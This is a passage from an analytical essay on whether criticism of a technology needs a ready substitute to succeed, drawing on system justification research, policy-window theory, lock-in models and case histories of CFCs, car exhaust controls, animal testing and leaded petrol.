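Kay had earlier worked with the psychologists Kristin Laurin and Steven Shepherd on how people judge arrangements they cannot leave. The work belongs to system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated to see the social systems they live under as fair. *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (Laurin, Shepherd and Kay, 2010) reported three experiments. People who read that their country was difficult to leave defended it more strongly, even on matters unrelated to emigration. A further experiment found a similar pattern in students' views of their university.

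The Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System Are Likely to Defend the Status Quo* describes one of the experiments, which had 28 participants, all Canadian women. Half read that moving abroad would become easier over the next few years, and half read that it would become harder. All then read about inequality between men and women in Canada, including a 20% gap in starting salaries. The women who had read that moving would become harder were less likely to blame the gap on a systemic problem with their country.

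Laurin had set out the reasoning two years earlier in a master's thesis, *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality* (2008). She argued that unfairness is more threatening when people expect to live with it indefinitely, and so gives them more reason to explain it away. She compared this with research on couples, in which people who see few good alternatives to their partner are more committed and more inclined to excuse the partner's faults. Someone who sees no other way to get to work might likewise excuse the faults of cars.

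One experiment in the thesis complicates that inference. Laurin told 43 Canadians either that the share of women among top business executives would change or that it would stay about the same. She then measured their support for six unrelated programmes for disadvantaged groups, taking low support as a sign that they were defending the existing system. She predicted that people would defend the system less if they expected any change, even one that left women worse off, and she reported that they did defend it more when it seemed unlikely to change. If this is right, critics may not need a better product to weaken people's attachment to a technology, as long as users believe that the present arrangement won't last.

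Social psychologists use the term "cognitive alternatives" for the ability to imagine a different arrangement. The idea comes from social identity theory, which explains how group membership shapes people's behaviour. According to Laurin's summary of an experiment that John Turner and Rupert Brown published in 1978, members of low-status groups accepted their position unless they saw it as both illegitimate and likely to change. *Imagining a Sustainable World* (2020), by the psychologists J. D. Wright, Michael Schmitt and colleagues, applied the idea to the environment with a questionnaire on how easily people could picture a sustainable society. People who found this easier were more willing to take part in environmental activism. This is a correlation, and activists may simply spend more time picturing such societies.

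Attempts to replicate the theory's findings have had mixed results. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* (Jylhä, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat, with 567 people, of an experiment in which defenders of the status quo had become more willing to protect the environment when a message presented this as protecting their way of life. This time, the message made no clear difference to what such people intended to do, though it did affect their willingness to sign petitions. FORRT's online index of replications records that a Japanese team failed in 2026 to reproduce a finding from *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* (Kay and others, 2005). Neither team retested the emigration experiments. A review of the theory by Friesen, Laurin and colleagues (2018) lists inescapability among the conditions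 that prompt people to defend the status quo, but Laurin, Shepherd and Kay were among its authors.

The same tendency can help critics once they have won. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) studied real policies as they took effect, including a San Francisco ban on the sale of plastic water bottles. People surveyed on the Tuesday after the ban began viewed it more favourably than people surveyed on the Tuesday before (Association for Psychological Science, *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*). The two groups may have differed in other ways, since Laurin recruited them through Facebook advertisements. Still, users who expect to hate a ban may come to tolerate it sooner than they think, and this is perhaps more likely when a substitute such as tap water is nearby.

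### Asking for something definite

Critics who have persuaded people that a harm is real still have to get somebody to act. In *The Outcomes of Homeless Mobilization* (2000), the sociologists Daniel Cress and David Snow compared 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities to study how organisations do this. They looked for four kinds of result: a seat on bodies that made homelessness policy, resources for the organisation, legal rights, and practical relief such as shelter or housing.

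Cress and Snow used fieldwork to record which of six advantages each organisation had. Four were being viable as an organisation, using disruptive tactics, having allies on the city council, and having the support of a city agency. The other two were publicly stating a clear and specific *diagnostic frame* (an account of what is wrong and who is to blame) and a clear and specific *prognostic frame* (an account of what should be done about it).

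They then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding which combinations of conditions go with an outcome when there are too few cases for ordinary statistics. The researcher marks each condition as present or absent, lists the combinations that led to success, and removes conditions that make no difference. Suppose two groups succeeded with a clear diagnosis and a clear remedy, but only one had allies on the council. If the groups were otherwise alike, the researcher drops allies because they weren't needed in that combination.

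In the study, several combinations of factors led to success. Viable organisation, a clear diagnosis and a clear remedy stood out as important, while how much disruption helped depended on the political setting. On this evidence, campaigners have as much reason to explain the problem well as to name a remedy. The study doesn't suggest that a good remedy can make up for a poor diagnosis.

Six conditions that can each be present or absent produce 64 possible combinations. Fifteen organisations can represent at most 15 of them, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about the other 49 or more. Judging whether a remedy is "clear" also takes interpretation, and a researcher who knows that a group won may find its demands clearer in retrospect.

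The findings apply only partly to technology. City officials already knew how to open a shelter or add a seat to a task force, so the organisations had to say what they wanted and from whom, but nobody had to invent it. Cress and Snow's result therefore supports constructive criticism in Geuss's sense. It supports Crawford's demand less strongly, because a clear request for a withdrawal can leave open what users will do afterwards.

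### Getting a decision

Officials often know about a problem for years before they act on it. The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain the delay in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with people in and around the United States government about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He described three processes that run largely independently of one another:

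- **Problems.** Officials come to see a condition as something they should deal with, often because of a disaster or a change in a statistic.
- **Policies.** Specialists work out proposals and argue about them for years. A proposal is more likely to survive if it is technically feasible, fits the specialists' values, and looks affordable and acceptable to politicians and the public.
- **Politics.** Elections, changes of staff, organised interests and the national mood alter what leaders are willing to do.

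Change becomes likely when problems, proposals and politics come together during what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period in which action is possible. Policy entrepreneurs, his term for people who have invested time or money in a proposal, wait for such a window and then present their proposal as the answer to whatever is worrying officials. In Kingdon's account, supporters of urban mass transit kept offering the same alternative to the car as criticism of the car changed. They promoted it first as a cure for traffic congestion, then as a way to reduce air pollution, and during the energy crisis as a way to save fuel.

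Kingdon separated the subjects that officials pay serious attention to from the shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on. He argued that a problem or a political event can put a subject on the longer list by itself, but that the subject seldom reaches the shorter one without a worked-out proposal. So a critic with no alternative can get hearings, inquiries and headlines, but is less likely to get a law. The EPA's finding on aircraft lead looks like an example, since officials formally recognised the danger well before the country had an agreed replacement fuel.

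The best reason to develop substitutes before anyone in power asks for them is that working out a proposal takes time, and an opportunity for change may last only months. A critic who starts looking for an alternative after a disaster will probably find that officials have already adopted someone else's.

However, a "proposal" in Kingdon's sense is a policy, and a bill to ban a product can be complete and well drafted even when no replacement product exists. His account does require officials to think the policy feasible. A substitute on the market is strong evidence of that, but officials may accept weaker evidence, such as a promising prototype or a belief that people can manage without the product. His account is also easier to apply to the past than to the future. Once a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment that preceded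 it. A fair test would also need cases where all three were present and no law passed.

### Firms that gain from a ban

A substitute also changes who profits when the old technology goes. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a pattern he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Some American towns and states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Both groups favoured the laws, and politicians could defend them in public with the Baptists' reasons.

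Yandle argued that lasting regulation often has both "Baptists", who support it on moral grounds, and "bootleggers", who profit from it. In disputes over technology, the critics are the Baptists and the owner of a substitute is the bootlegger. People most often cite the example of DuPont's position on CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer.

An invented example shows why an industry can split over a ban. Suppose customers buy 90 units of an old product and 10 of its substitute each year. Two firms each sell 30% of the old product and make a profit of 1 on each unit. The first firm also sells half of the substitutes, at a profit of 5 each. After a ban, customers buy only 80 substitutes because the price is higher, and the first firm still sells half.

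| | Yearly profit before the ban | Yearly profit after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that also sells the substitute | 27 + 25 = 52 | 200 |
| Firm that sells only the old product | 27 | 0 |

The first firm has a reason to support the critics, because without the ban it might wait many years for customers to switch to the more expensive product. The second firm has a reason to fight them. Something like this happened with light bulbs. In March 2007 Philips, a large maker of traditional incandescent bulbs that also sold more efficient kinds, joined environmental and energy-saving groups in a campaign to phase out inefficient bulbs in the United States within about ten years. Congress passed efficiency standards for bulbs that December.

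An industrial ally brings money, lobbyists and technical evidence that the substitute works. Officials are also more likely to believe a ban is workable when a manufacturer says it is. But the ally wants a rule that suits its product, which may not be the rule that removes the most harm. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) documents one such case. Power stations could reduce sulphur pollution by burning low-sulphur coal from the western United States or by fitting scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal feared losing customers to western producers. They and some environmental groups backed rules requiring new power stations to remove a set percentage of the sulphur, whatever coal they burned. Western coal lost much of its advantage, although it was the cheaper way to get cleaner air in many places.

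Yandle drew his pattern from experience and did not test it systematically. The pattern is also easy to find in hindsight, because almost any rule makes somebody richer. To show that a firm's support mattered, one would need evidence that the rule would have failed or come later without it. Governments elsewhere were considering similar light bulb rules, so Philips may have backed a change that was already coming.

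### Alternatives that displaced little

Even with these advantages, people who build good alternatives do not regularly displace the technologies they dislike. The appropriate-technology movement of the 1970s tried to do so. It took much of its inspiration from the economist E. F. Schumacher, whose book *Small Is Beautiful* (1973) called for technologies that were cheap, small in scale and controlled by the people who used them. As Crawford would wish, its members both criticized existing technologies and built alternatives, including solar water heaters, small wind turbines, composting toilets and greenhouses that also held fish tanks. They also had some official support, including a National Center for Appropriate Technology that the American government began funding in 1976.

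The movement replaced very little existing technology in the United States. When oil prices fell in the mid-1980s and the federal tax credit for home solar equipment expired, much of the market for solar water heaters disappeared. The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), blamed the members' assumption that people would adopt better devices once they had seen them, and said the movement gave too little thought to the economic and political power behind the existing ones. The historian Carroll Pursell, in a 1993 history of the movement, also stressed opposition from interests that profited from large-scale technology.

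The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the devices were not viable for most households. A composting toilet takes more work than a flush toilet, and a solar heater may pay for itself only when oil is expensive. In Denmark, by contrast, amateurs and small workshops built wind turbines in the 1970s that started a large industry. From 1979 the Danish state paid 30% of the price of a new turbine, which helped the builders find buyers while their machines were still expensive and unreliable. They used those years to improve them.

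### Lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how an alternative can lose even when it would have been better for everybody. He studied technologies with increasing returns, which become more valuable to each user as more people adopt them, because makers learn to produce them more cheaply, repairers learn to fix them, and other firms design products that fit them. The numbers below follow Arthur's simplest example, in which users arrive one after another and each chooses the technology that benefits them more at that moment.

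| People who have already adopted that technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first user chooses A because it is worth 10 and B is worth 4. That choice makes A slightly better for the second user, while B is still worth 4 because nobody has adopted it, so everyone chooses A. The hundred-and-first user gets 20, but would have got 34 from B if the first hundred had chosen it. Nobody has made a mistake, and no single user can improve matters by switching. Arthur called this outcome lock-in, and it is one way a technology becomes entrenched.

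In a fuller version of the model, chance determines which technology wins. Half of the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose someone who prefers A values it at 10 and B at 8, with 0.1 added to each technology's value for every person who has already adopted it. This person will choose B once B leads by more than 20 adopters, since 20 × 0.1 cancels the difference of 2. If enough people who prefer B arrive early, B gains such a lead. From then on both kinds of user choose B, so its lead keeps growing.

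Not everyone accepts that lock-in often preserves inferior technologies. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economist Paul David described in 1985 as a layout that survived although a faster one existed. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for the faster layout was poor, and that some of it came from tests connected with August Dvorak, who invented that layout. They also argued more generally that if a switch would benefit users by more than it costs, somebody can make money by organising it, for example by lending out the new product or by paying the first users to change.

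That argument is strongest when users bear the harm. A typist slowed by a keyboard has a reason to pay for a better one. But a firm that organised a switch to unleaded aviation fuel could not charge the airport's neighbours for the benefit, so a change can satisfy the accounting rule without earning anyone a profit.

In Arthur's example, delay also makes change more expensive. Suppose an authority wants people to adopt B and pays each new user the difference between the two payoffs until B can compete without help. If it starts before anyone has adopted either technology, it has to pay 20 users a total of 63. If it starts after 100 people have adopted A, it has to pay 54 users a total of about 435, nearly seven times as much. Acting early is cheaper, but at that point B's payoff is 4 and A's is 10, so an official would need unusual foresight to know that B was the one to support.

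## How criticism and regulation bring substitutes into being

Officials who cannot tell which substitute deserves support can restrict the established technology and leave its makers and users to find a replacement. Where this works, criticism leads to the restriction and the restriction leads to the alternative, so critics do not need to offer an alternative first. The best-studied example is the end of CFCs, though scholars still disagree about whether the substitutes or the pressure came first.

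### Spray cans, refrigerators and the ozone layer

CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, have low toxicity and cost little to make. By the 1970s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans, and to clean electronic parts. The American company DuPont, which sold them as Freon, had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity, according to *There's Money in the Air*, a study of the company's strategy (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

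In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. Molina and Rowland warned of this possible harm without having a better refrigerant to offer.

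Critics of CFCs had their first success with spray cans. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, said it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed as consumers turned away from the chemicals, and this shift put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States ended most use of CFCs in aerosols in 1978. A DuPont spokesman complained that the schedule left the company "without a short-term replacement for aerosol products".

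DuPont's customers were in a better position, because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants existed before spray cans were criticized. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) therefore describes the aerosol bans as costing essentially nothing, and finds no sign that they stimulated research on new chemicals.

Refrigerators and air conditioners still needed a fluid with much the same physical properties as a CFC. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* records that DuPont spent about $70 million on the search in the second half of the 1970s. By 1980 the company had found several compounds that seemed safe enough for some uses, but they all cost more than CFCs. The pressure then eased, because the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4% and the new Reagan administration disliked regulation.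 DuPont stopped funding the research. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Environmental groups called for immediate cuts in CFCs, and EPA officials said that only an 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. In September 1986 DuPont changed its position and issued a statement supporting an international limit on emissions. The company complained that neither the market nor regulators had given companies a reason to develop substitutes, but said that with the right incentives companies could introduce them in volume in roughly five years. Maxwell and Briscoe think this admission greatly strengthened the case for a phase-out.

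In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing that industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by 1998. They also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and threatened to ban imports of goods made with CFCs. Six months later DuPont endorsed a complete end to production, although its officials said that alternatives for refrigeration were still at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

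### Were the substitutes already there?

Many people conclude that the treaty was easy because the substitutes were ready. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives and so stood to gain from an agreement. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* supports this view, reporting that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. In 1988 the head of DuPont's Freon division spoke of "a billion-pound market".

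An economic model that Scott Barrett published in 1994 supports the same conclusion. In the model, each country pays for its own pollution cuts while every country shares the benefit, so each would rather the others made the cuts. Barrett showed that a large group of countries will then keep to an agreement only when cuts are cheap. But countries would make most of those cuts anyway, so the agreement adds little. On this reading, the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it required little beyond what the signatories would have done on their own.

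To test the idea, Dugoua listed 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs and searched for their names in US patents and a large database of scientific articles. The number of mentions in both was low and nearly flat before 1987, then rose steeply. The rise alone proves little, since chemical research might have been growing in all areas.

She therefore needed molecules that resembled the candidates but had nothing to do with ozone. She took them from a list of hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which also have many industrial uses. She removed three that firms had proposed as CFC substitutes and others that appeared in far more documents. From the rest she chose the 28 whose earlier trend was closest to that of the candidates. The estimated effect of the treaty is then a difference between two differences:

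**effect = (candidates after − candidates before) − (comparison molecules after − comparison molecules before)**

Dugoua found that for 1988 to 1992, the annual number of patents mentioning the average candidate rose by about 21 more than the number mentioning the average comparison molecule. This was an increase of almost 400%, since the average candidate had appeared in only 5.4 patents a year before the treaty. For articles, the increase was about 13 a year on a base of 2.2, or 576%.

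These percentages vary between versions of the paper. Dugoua's 2021 working paper, *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, gave 400% for patents and 500% for articles. The 2023 text, dated three days before a journal accepted the paper, repeats those figures in its introduction and gives the 576% in its results. The abstract of the journal article, Dugoua (2025), gives no percentages but still concludes that the treaty increased research.

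A second method in the 2023 text gives much smaller increases. Dugoua treated the 14 candidates as one group and compared them with a weighted mixture of other molecules that had followed the same path up to 1985. Patents rose by about 135% and articles by 177%. Double counting is one likely reason for the gap. Nearly 40% of the patents mention more than one candidate, and a patent that lists four counts four times in the first method but only once in the second. "More than doubled" is therefore a safer summary than "rose fivefold".

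The study also has limits that neither method removes. Twelve of the 14 candidates come from a report of December 1988, when companies had already begun to choose which molecules to pursue, so the list may favour those that attracted research. The comparison molecules cannot separate the effect of the treaty from that of the news about the ozone hole, since neither affected them. Dugoua tried to rule out the possibility that the news worked through consumer pressure by looking at six candidates with purely industrial uses. Patents on these rose sharply too. But the news could also have led firms to expect strict rules even without an agreement in Montreal.

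Dugoua's evidence is stronger against the claim that companies hid working substitutes. A firm with a secret process would have rushed to patent it before its rivals once the treaty created a market. She found that applications rose only gradually in the months after September 1987, although DuPont and its competitor Allied filed some influential patents within weeks. Of the 566 firms that filed patents related to the candidate substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before.

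### A molecule is not yet a product

Both sides can be partly right, because they mean different things by "substitute". Chemists had known the candidate molecules for decades, but a refrigerator maker needed a fluid in bulk, proof that it would not poison factory workers, and a compressor and lubricant that worked with it. The history of HFC-134a shows how wide the gap between a known molecule and a usable refrigerant could be. The dates come from Dialogue Earth and from Seidel, Ye and Andersen (2015), in *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*.

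| Date | Pressure on CFCs | State of HFC-134a |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Scientists and consumers object to spray cans | DuPont identifies it as a replacement |
| 1980 | EPA proposes controls beyond aerosols | DuPont patents a way to make it |
| 1987 | Treaty requires a 50% cut | Laboratories make small quantities, and long-term toxicity tests have not begun |
| 1990 | Treaty parties agree to end the main CFCs by 2000 | DuPont and ICI open the first commercial plants |
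| 1994 | Main CFCs must end by 1996 | Producers make about 50,000 tonnes |

In 1988 a panel of chemical experts convened by the EPA estimated that new compounds would take five to ten years to reach the market. It named the lack of global controls on CFCs as the biggest barrier. Once controls existed, the first plants opened in two years. Early forecasts had put the price of HFC-134a at three to eight times that of CFCs, but by 2015 it was slightly more than double, adjusted for inflation. Companies overestimated both the time and the cost, which is a reason for caution when an industry says that no viable alternative exists.

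New chemicals also played only a small part in replacing ozone-depleting substances. Seidel and colleagues report that recycling, reduced leakage and methods that needed no similar chemical replaced up to 85% of these substances. Several of these methods were available in 1987, so Sunstein's view fits them better than it fits refrigerants.

For refrigeration, then, critics won a 50% cut when nobody could buy a viable substitute for the main uses. This counts against the claim that criticism never works without a substitute, though the prospect of one may still have mattered. DuPont could promise one within five years because of research it had done in the 1970s, which it began after Molina and Rowland's warning. The political scientist Karen Litfin called this a chicken-and-egg situation: "without regulation there could be no substitutes", and many people thought there could be no regulation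 without the promise of substitutes.

### Who decides what is feasible

Falkner argues that the companies had "technological power", the power to direct innovation and bring its results to market, and he objects to accounts in which governments set rules and firms obey. Governments never seriously considered searching for substitutes themselves. They had to rely on companies to tell them what was possible, and each tightening of the treaty followed what companies had decided they could do.

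In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the political scientist Peter Haas gives more credit to a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials, who collected the evidence and took it to governments and manufacturers. DuPont likewise said it had simply followed the science. Falkner replies that the March 1988 scientific report did not require any particular policy, and that DuPont could have defended the Montreal limits as a reasonable compromise, as most CFC users did. He may be right, but DuPont was unlikely to abandon a profitable product without such a report, so the two explanations are compatible.

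DuPont also had commercial reasons to start supporting controls. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and American prices had stagnated since the aerosol ban left manufacturers with too much capacity. The substitutes would be harder to make and sell at higher prices, with fewer competitors. DuPont therefore fits Yandle's pattern of a firm that gains from the rule that moral campaigners want. However, it opposed further controls until 1986, and the campaigners had to create most of the threat of regulation themselves.

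Users mattered as much as producers, and they behaved very differently under the same treaty. Electronics companies had long insisted that they could not clean circuit boards without the solvent CFC-113. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small Florida firm, Petroferm, announced that a cleaner made from natural materials would work. Other manufacturers changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992. Falkner points out that the solvent was a tiny part of the cost of a circuit board and that electronics companies were used to redesigning their processes.

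Refrigerator makers worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to provide a new fluid. Greenpeace did not want to wait, so in 1992 it persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, a known technology that the industry had rejected. Larger German companies attacked the idea, then copied it. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German market for household refrigerators. In the United States, safety rules for flammable refrigerants kept them out, and manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a, a greenhouse gas that later became a problem of its own. Greenpeace had done what Crawford asks of critics, but it needed a manufacturer, and it succeeded only where officials allowed the product's sale.

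### How one cut makes the next cheaper

Dugoua responds to Barrett's theory by adding the assumption that cutting pollution now reduces the cost of cutting it later. To see why this matters, suppose an industry uses CFCs in ten ways. Ending the easiest use costs 1, the next costs 2, and so on up to 10, while the benefit of ending each use is 5. Governments will agree to end the first five uses.

Suppose engineers learn from this work and the cost of every remaining change falls by 40%. Uses that would have cost 6, 7 and 8 to end now cost 3.6, 4.2 and 4.8, so governments agree to end these too. The last two still cost 5.4 and 6, but another 40% fall brings them to about 3.2 and 3.6. Governments have now ended all ten uses, though they would have rejected a complete ban in the first round.

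The treaty followed roughly this course, starting with a 50% cut, then adopting a full phase-out in 1990 and an earlier deadline in 1992. Panels of experts made these steps easier by reporting regularly on the state of the alternatives. In 1989 they judged a cut of more than 95% feasible by 2000, and in 1991 they said industry could end virtually all use between 1995 and 1997. However, the example depends on costs falling. If engineers learn nothing useful from the first five uses, the process stops at half.

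### Limits that no car could meet

In Montreal, negotiators asked for a cut that companies thought they could manage. The US Congress had been bolder in 1970, when it used technology forcing. This means setting a legal standard that no existing product can meet so that firms develop one that does. The Clean Air Act of that year required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in exhaust by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. Legislators chose the figure to protect health, without evidence that any car could reach it.

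Pressure had been building since the early 1950s, when the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that sunlight turns car exhaust into the kind of smog found in Los Angeles. He did not propose a cleaner engine, and carmakers said for years that they were looking for a remedy. California eventually passed a law that would require exhaust controls once the state had approved two working devices from any manufacturer. In 1964 it approved four, all from outside companies. The carmakers had said they could not be ready before the 1967 models, but they were then able to equip their 1966 models with their own controls.

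The catalytic converter, a device that could meet the 1970 limits, already existed in rough form. The engineer Eugene Houdry had patented one in the 1950s. In a converter, exhaust flows over a metal such as platinum, which helps carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. But lead from petrol coats the metal and stops it from working, so cars with converters needed unleaded petrol. The EPA therefore ordered larger filling stations to offer it from July 1974. Demand for this second substitute grew because new cars needed it.

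The law let the EPA grant a one-year delay to companies that had made a serious effort to comply. Carmakers asked for the delay in 1972, and General Motors warned that having to fit converters to all its cars might halt production. The EPA refused, but a federal court weakened its case by telling it to reconsider. The carmakers' case had also weakened, because Honda had built an engine that met the 1975 limits without a converter. In April 1973 the EPA granted the delay but set interim limits, which were strict enough in California that most cars sold there would need converters.

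General Motors then put converters on nearly all its 1975 models nationwide, partly because the converters let engineers tune the engines to use less fuel. The limits were delayed again in 1974, 1975 and 1977. Carmakers had to meet the original limit on unburned fuel in 1980 and the one on carbon monoxide in 1981. By then they had a converter that also removed nitrogen oxides, but Congress had loosened the nitrogen oxide limit, and the original one did not apply nationally until the mid-1990s.

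Carmakers missed the deadline by five or six years for two pollutants and by nearly two decades for the third, but it still changed what they did. Within five years of the law, a device that the industry had called unworkable was standard equipment on most new American cars. Carmakers might have adopted it without the Clean Air Act, but their record in the two decades before the law gives little reason to think so.

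### Rabbits and cosmetics

Critics can also press a company to look for a substitute without any law. Henry Spira, a New York schoolteacher, did this in his campaign against the Draize test, in which technicians put a substance into rabbits' eyes and score the damage. Cosmetics companies used the test to check that products such as shampoo would not injure customers. Spira knew the companies would not stop using it while they had no other way to check this. He first asked Revlon, the best-known of them, to spend 0.01 per cent of its revenue on finding an alternative.

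Revlon put Spira off for more than a year. In April 1980 his coalition took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*, asking how many rabbits Revlon blinded "for beauty's sake". That December the company gave Rockefeller University $750,000 for research into other methods. Avon soon matched the amount, and in 1981 the industry's trade association paid for a new research centre at Johns Hopkins University. Critics lack laboratories of their own, and Spira got around this by making the companies pay for the research.

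Finding substitutes took far longer than the campaign. Revlon stopped testing on animals in 1989, but the OECD, whose test guidelines many governments follow, did not accept the first replacements for part of the eye test until 2009. Scientists first had to agree on what counts as success. They usually judged a new method by how well it reproduced the rabbit results, but in a 1971 comparison, laboratories had scored the same substances very differently. A method could therefore fail to match the rabbit results and still correctly predict effects in people.

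The European Union was slow to turn the campaigners' demand into law. Its first ban on selling cosmetics with animal-tested ingredients was due in 1998, but officials postponed it twice because replacements were not ready. A new law in 2003 banned most such sales from 2009, but delayed the ban until 2013 where the animal tests were for long-term poisoning, effects on reproduction or the way a substance moves through the body. In 2010 an expert review for the European Commission concluded that scientists would not have full replacements for these tests by 2013 and could not say when they would, but the Commission kept the deadline.

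Companies kept selling cosmetics after the EU's full ban on the sale of animal-tested cosmetics took effect in March 2013. They relied on ingredients with existing safety data, inferred the effects of a substance from those of similar ones, or kept exposure so low that harm was unlikely. This was harder for companies with entirely new ingredients, but the difficulty was tolerable because thousands of ingredients were already available and few people badly need a new one. Applying the same ban to new medicines would do far more harm.

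Despite the ban, separate EU rules on chemicals can still require animal tests of cosmetic ingredients to protect the workers who handle them. In 2023 an EU court upheld such a requirement for two sunscreen ingredients used only in cosmetics.

More recent policies tend to set deadlines according to how developed the alternatives are. In November 2025 the British government said it aimed to end required animal tests for skin irritation, eye irritation and skin allergy by the end of 2026. Accepted replacements for these tests already exist. Studies of how drugs move through the bodies of dogs and monkeys are harder to replace, and the government promised only to reduce them by 2030. The US Food and Drug Administration began its move away from animal tests in 2025 with monoclonal antibodies, a class of drugs for which animal tests often predict human reactions poorly. As of 2026, more than forty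 years after Revlon's grant, there is no general replacement for animal tests of long-term or reproductive harm.

### When forcing works

These cases are mostly successes, so they may make forcing a substitute through regulation look easier than it is. In a less successful case, a 2007 US law required fuel companies to use 100 million gallons of fuel made from grass, wood and crop waste in 2010, rising to 16 billion gallons in 2022. Producers had made almost none by 2010, so the EPA cut that year's requirement to 6.5 million gallons and kept cutting the requirements for later years.

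One fault was that the law put the burden on the wrong firms. Oil refiners had to buy the new fuel or pay, but it was up to other companies to invent a cheap way to make it. A federal court pointed this out in 2013 when it struck down one year's requirement. DuPont and General Motors, by contrast, had laboratories, money and long experience with the product that the rules restricted. But even capable firms can't solve every problem in time, and in 2010 making cheap fuel from wood was probably harder than cleaning exhaust.

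A deadline also has to be credible. DuPont dropped its research in the early 1980s when controls seemed unlikely and revived it in 1986 when they seemed likely, though the chemistry had hardly changed. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures gave companies good reason to believe that the rules would last and that foreign competitors would face them too. A threat can also be too severe to be credible. Few people in 1973 believed the government would shut down the American car industry, and the carmakers knew this when they asked for more time.

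Regulators can force a change in technology more easily when an inspector can measure the result. Exhaust limits were set in grams per mile and CFC limits in tonnes, so a firm could choose any method, and both the firm and the regulator could tell whether it had complied. It is just as easy to check that a safety test used no rabbits, but much harder to check that the replacement test predicts human injury. This helps explain why replacing the rabbit test, a modest research problem, took decades.

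Lastly, some users will need longer than others to switch. The Montreal Protocol allowed exemptions for essential uses, and later for the pesticide methyl bromide. The US government asked DuPont to make CFCs for an extra year because 140 million cars had air conditioners that needed them. Such allowances make a strict rule easier to accept, but they also reward firms that did nothing. American carmakers planned to introduce cars with the new coolant only in 1994, the year DuPont had meant to stop making CFCs. The EPA's 1973 decision handled this problem better because it gave carmakers an extra year but required them to start fitting catalytic converters in California at once.

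## How the lack of an alternative keeps a technology in use

Before regulators grant an exemption of this kind, somebody has to decide that certain users have nothing to switch to. The lack of an alternative may be a fact about chemistry or cost, a legal finding that depends on who had to prove what, or a claim a seller makes to protect a product. The history of lead in fuel includes all of these.

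### Lead on the road

Engines knock when some of the fuel in a cylinder explodes by itself instead of burning smoothly outwards from the spark. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knocking, and a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon raised the rating cheaply. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who discovered this effect, told fellow chemists in 1925 that no other known material would do the job. Several workers had recently died making the additive, and health officials were considering whether to allow it.

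Midgley knew of another material, alcohol. He and his colleagues had tested and praised blends of petrol and alcohol a few years earlier, as the historian William Kovarik showed in a 2005 history of leaded petrol. But alcohol had to make up a large share of the fuel, so it cost refiners more, and General Motors could not control it through a patent. The claim that there was "no alternative" therefore meant that no other additive was as cheap or as profitable.

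By the 1970s, refiners could also raise petrol's octane by rearranging its molecules, and carmakers could design engines that needed less octane. Lead had protected the valve seats, the rings on which the valves close, in older engines, but new cars had hardened seats that didn't need it. Most drivers changed fuel when they changed cars. The EPA estimated in 1985 that removing about 90% of the lead still in petrol would cost roughly $600 million in the first full year and save several times as much in medical care and car repairs.

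### Lead in the air

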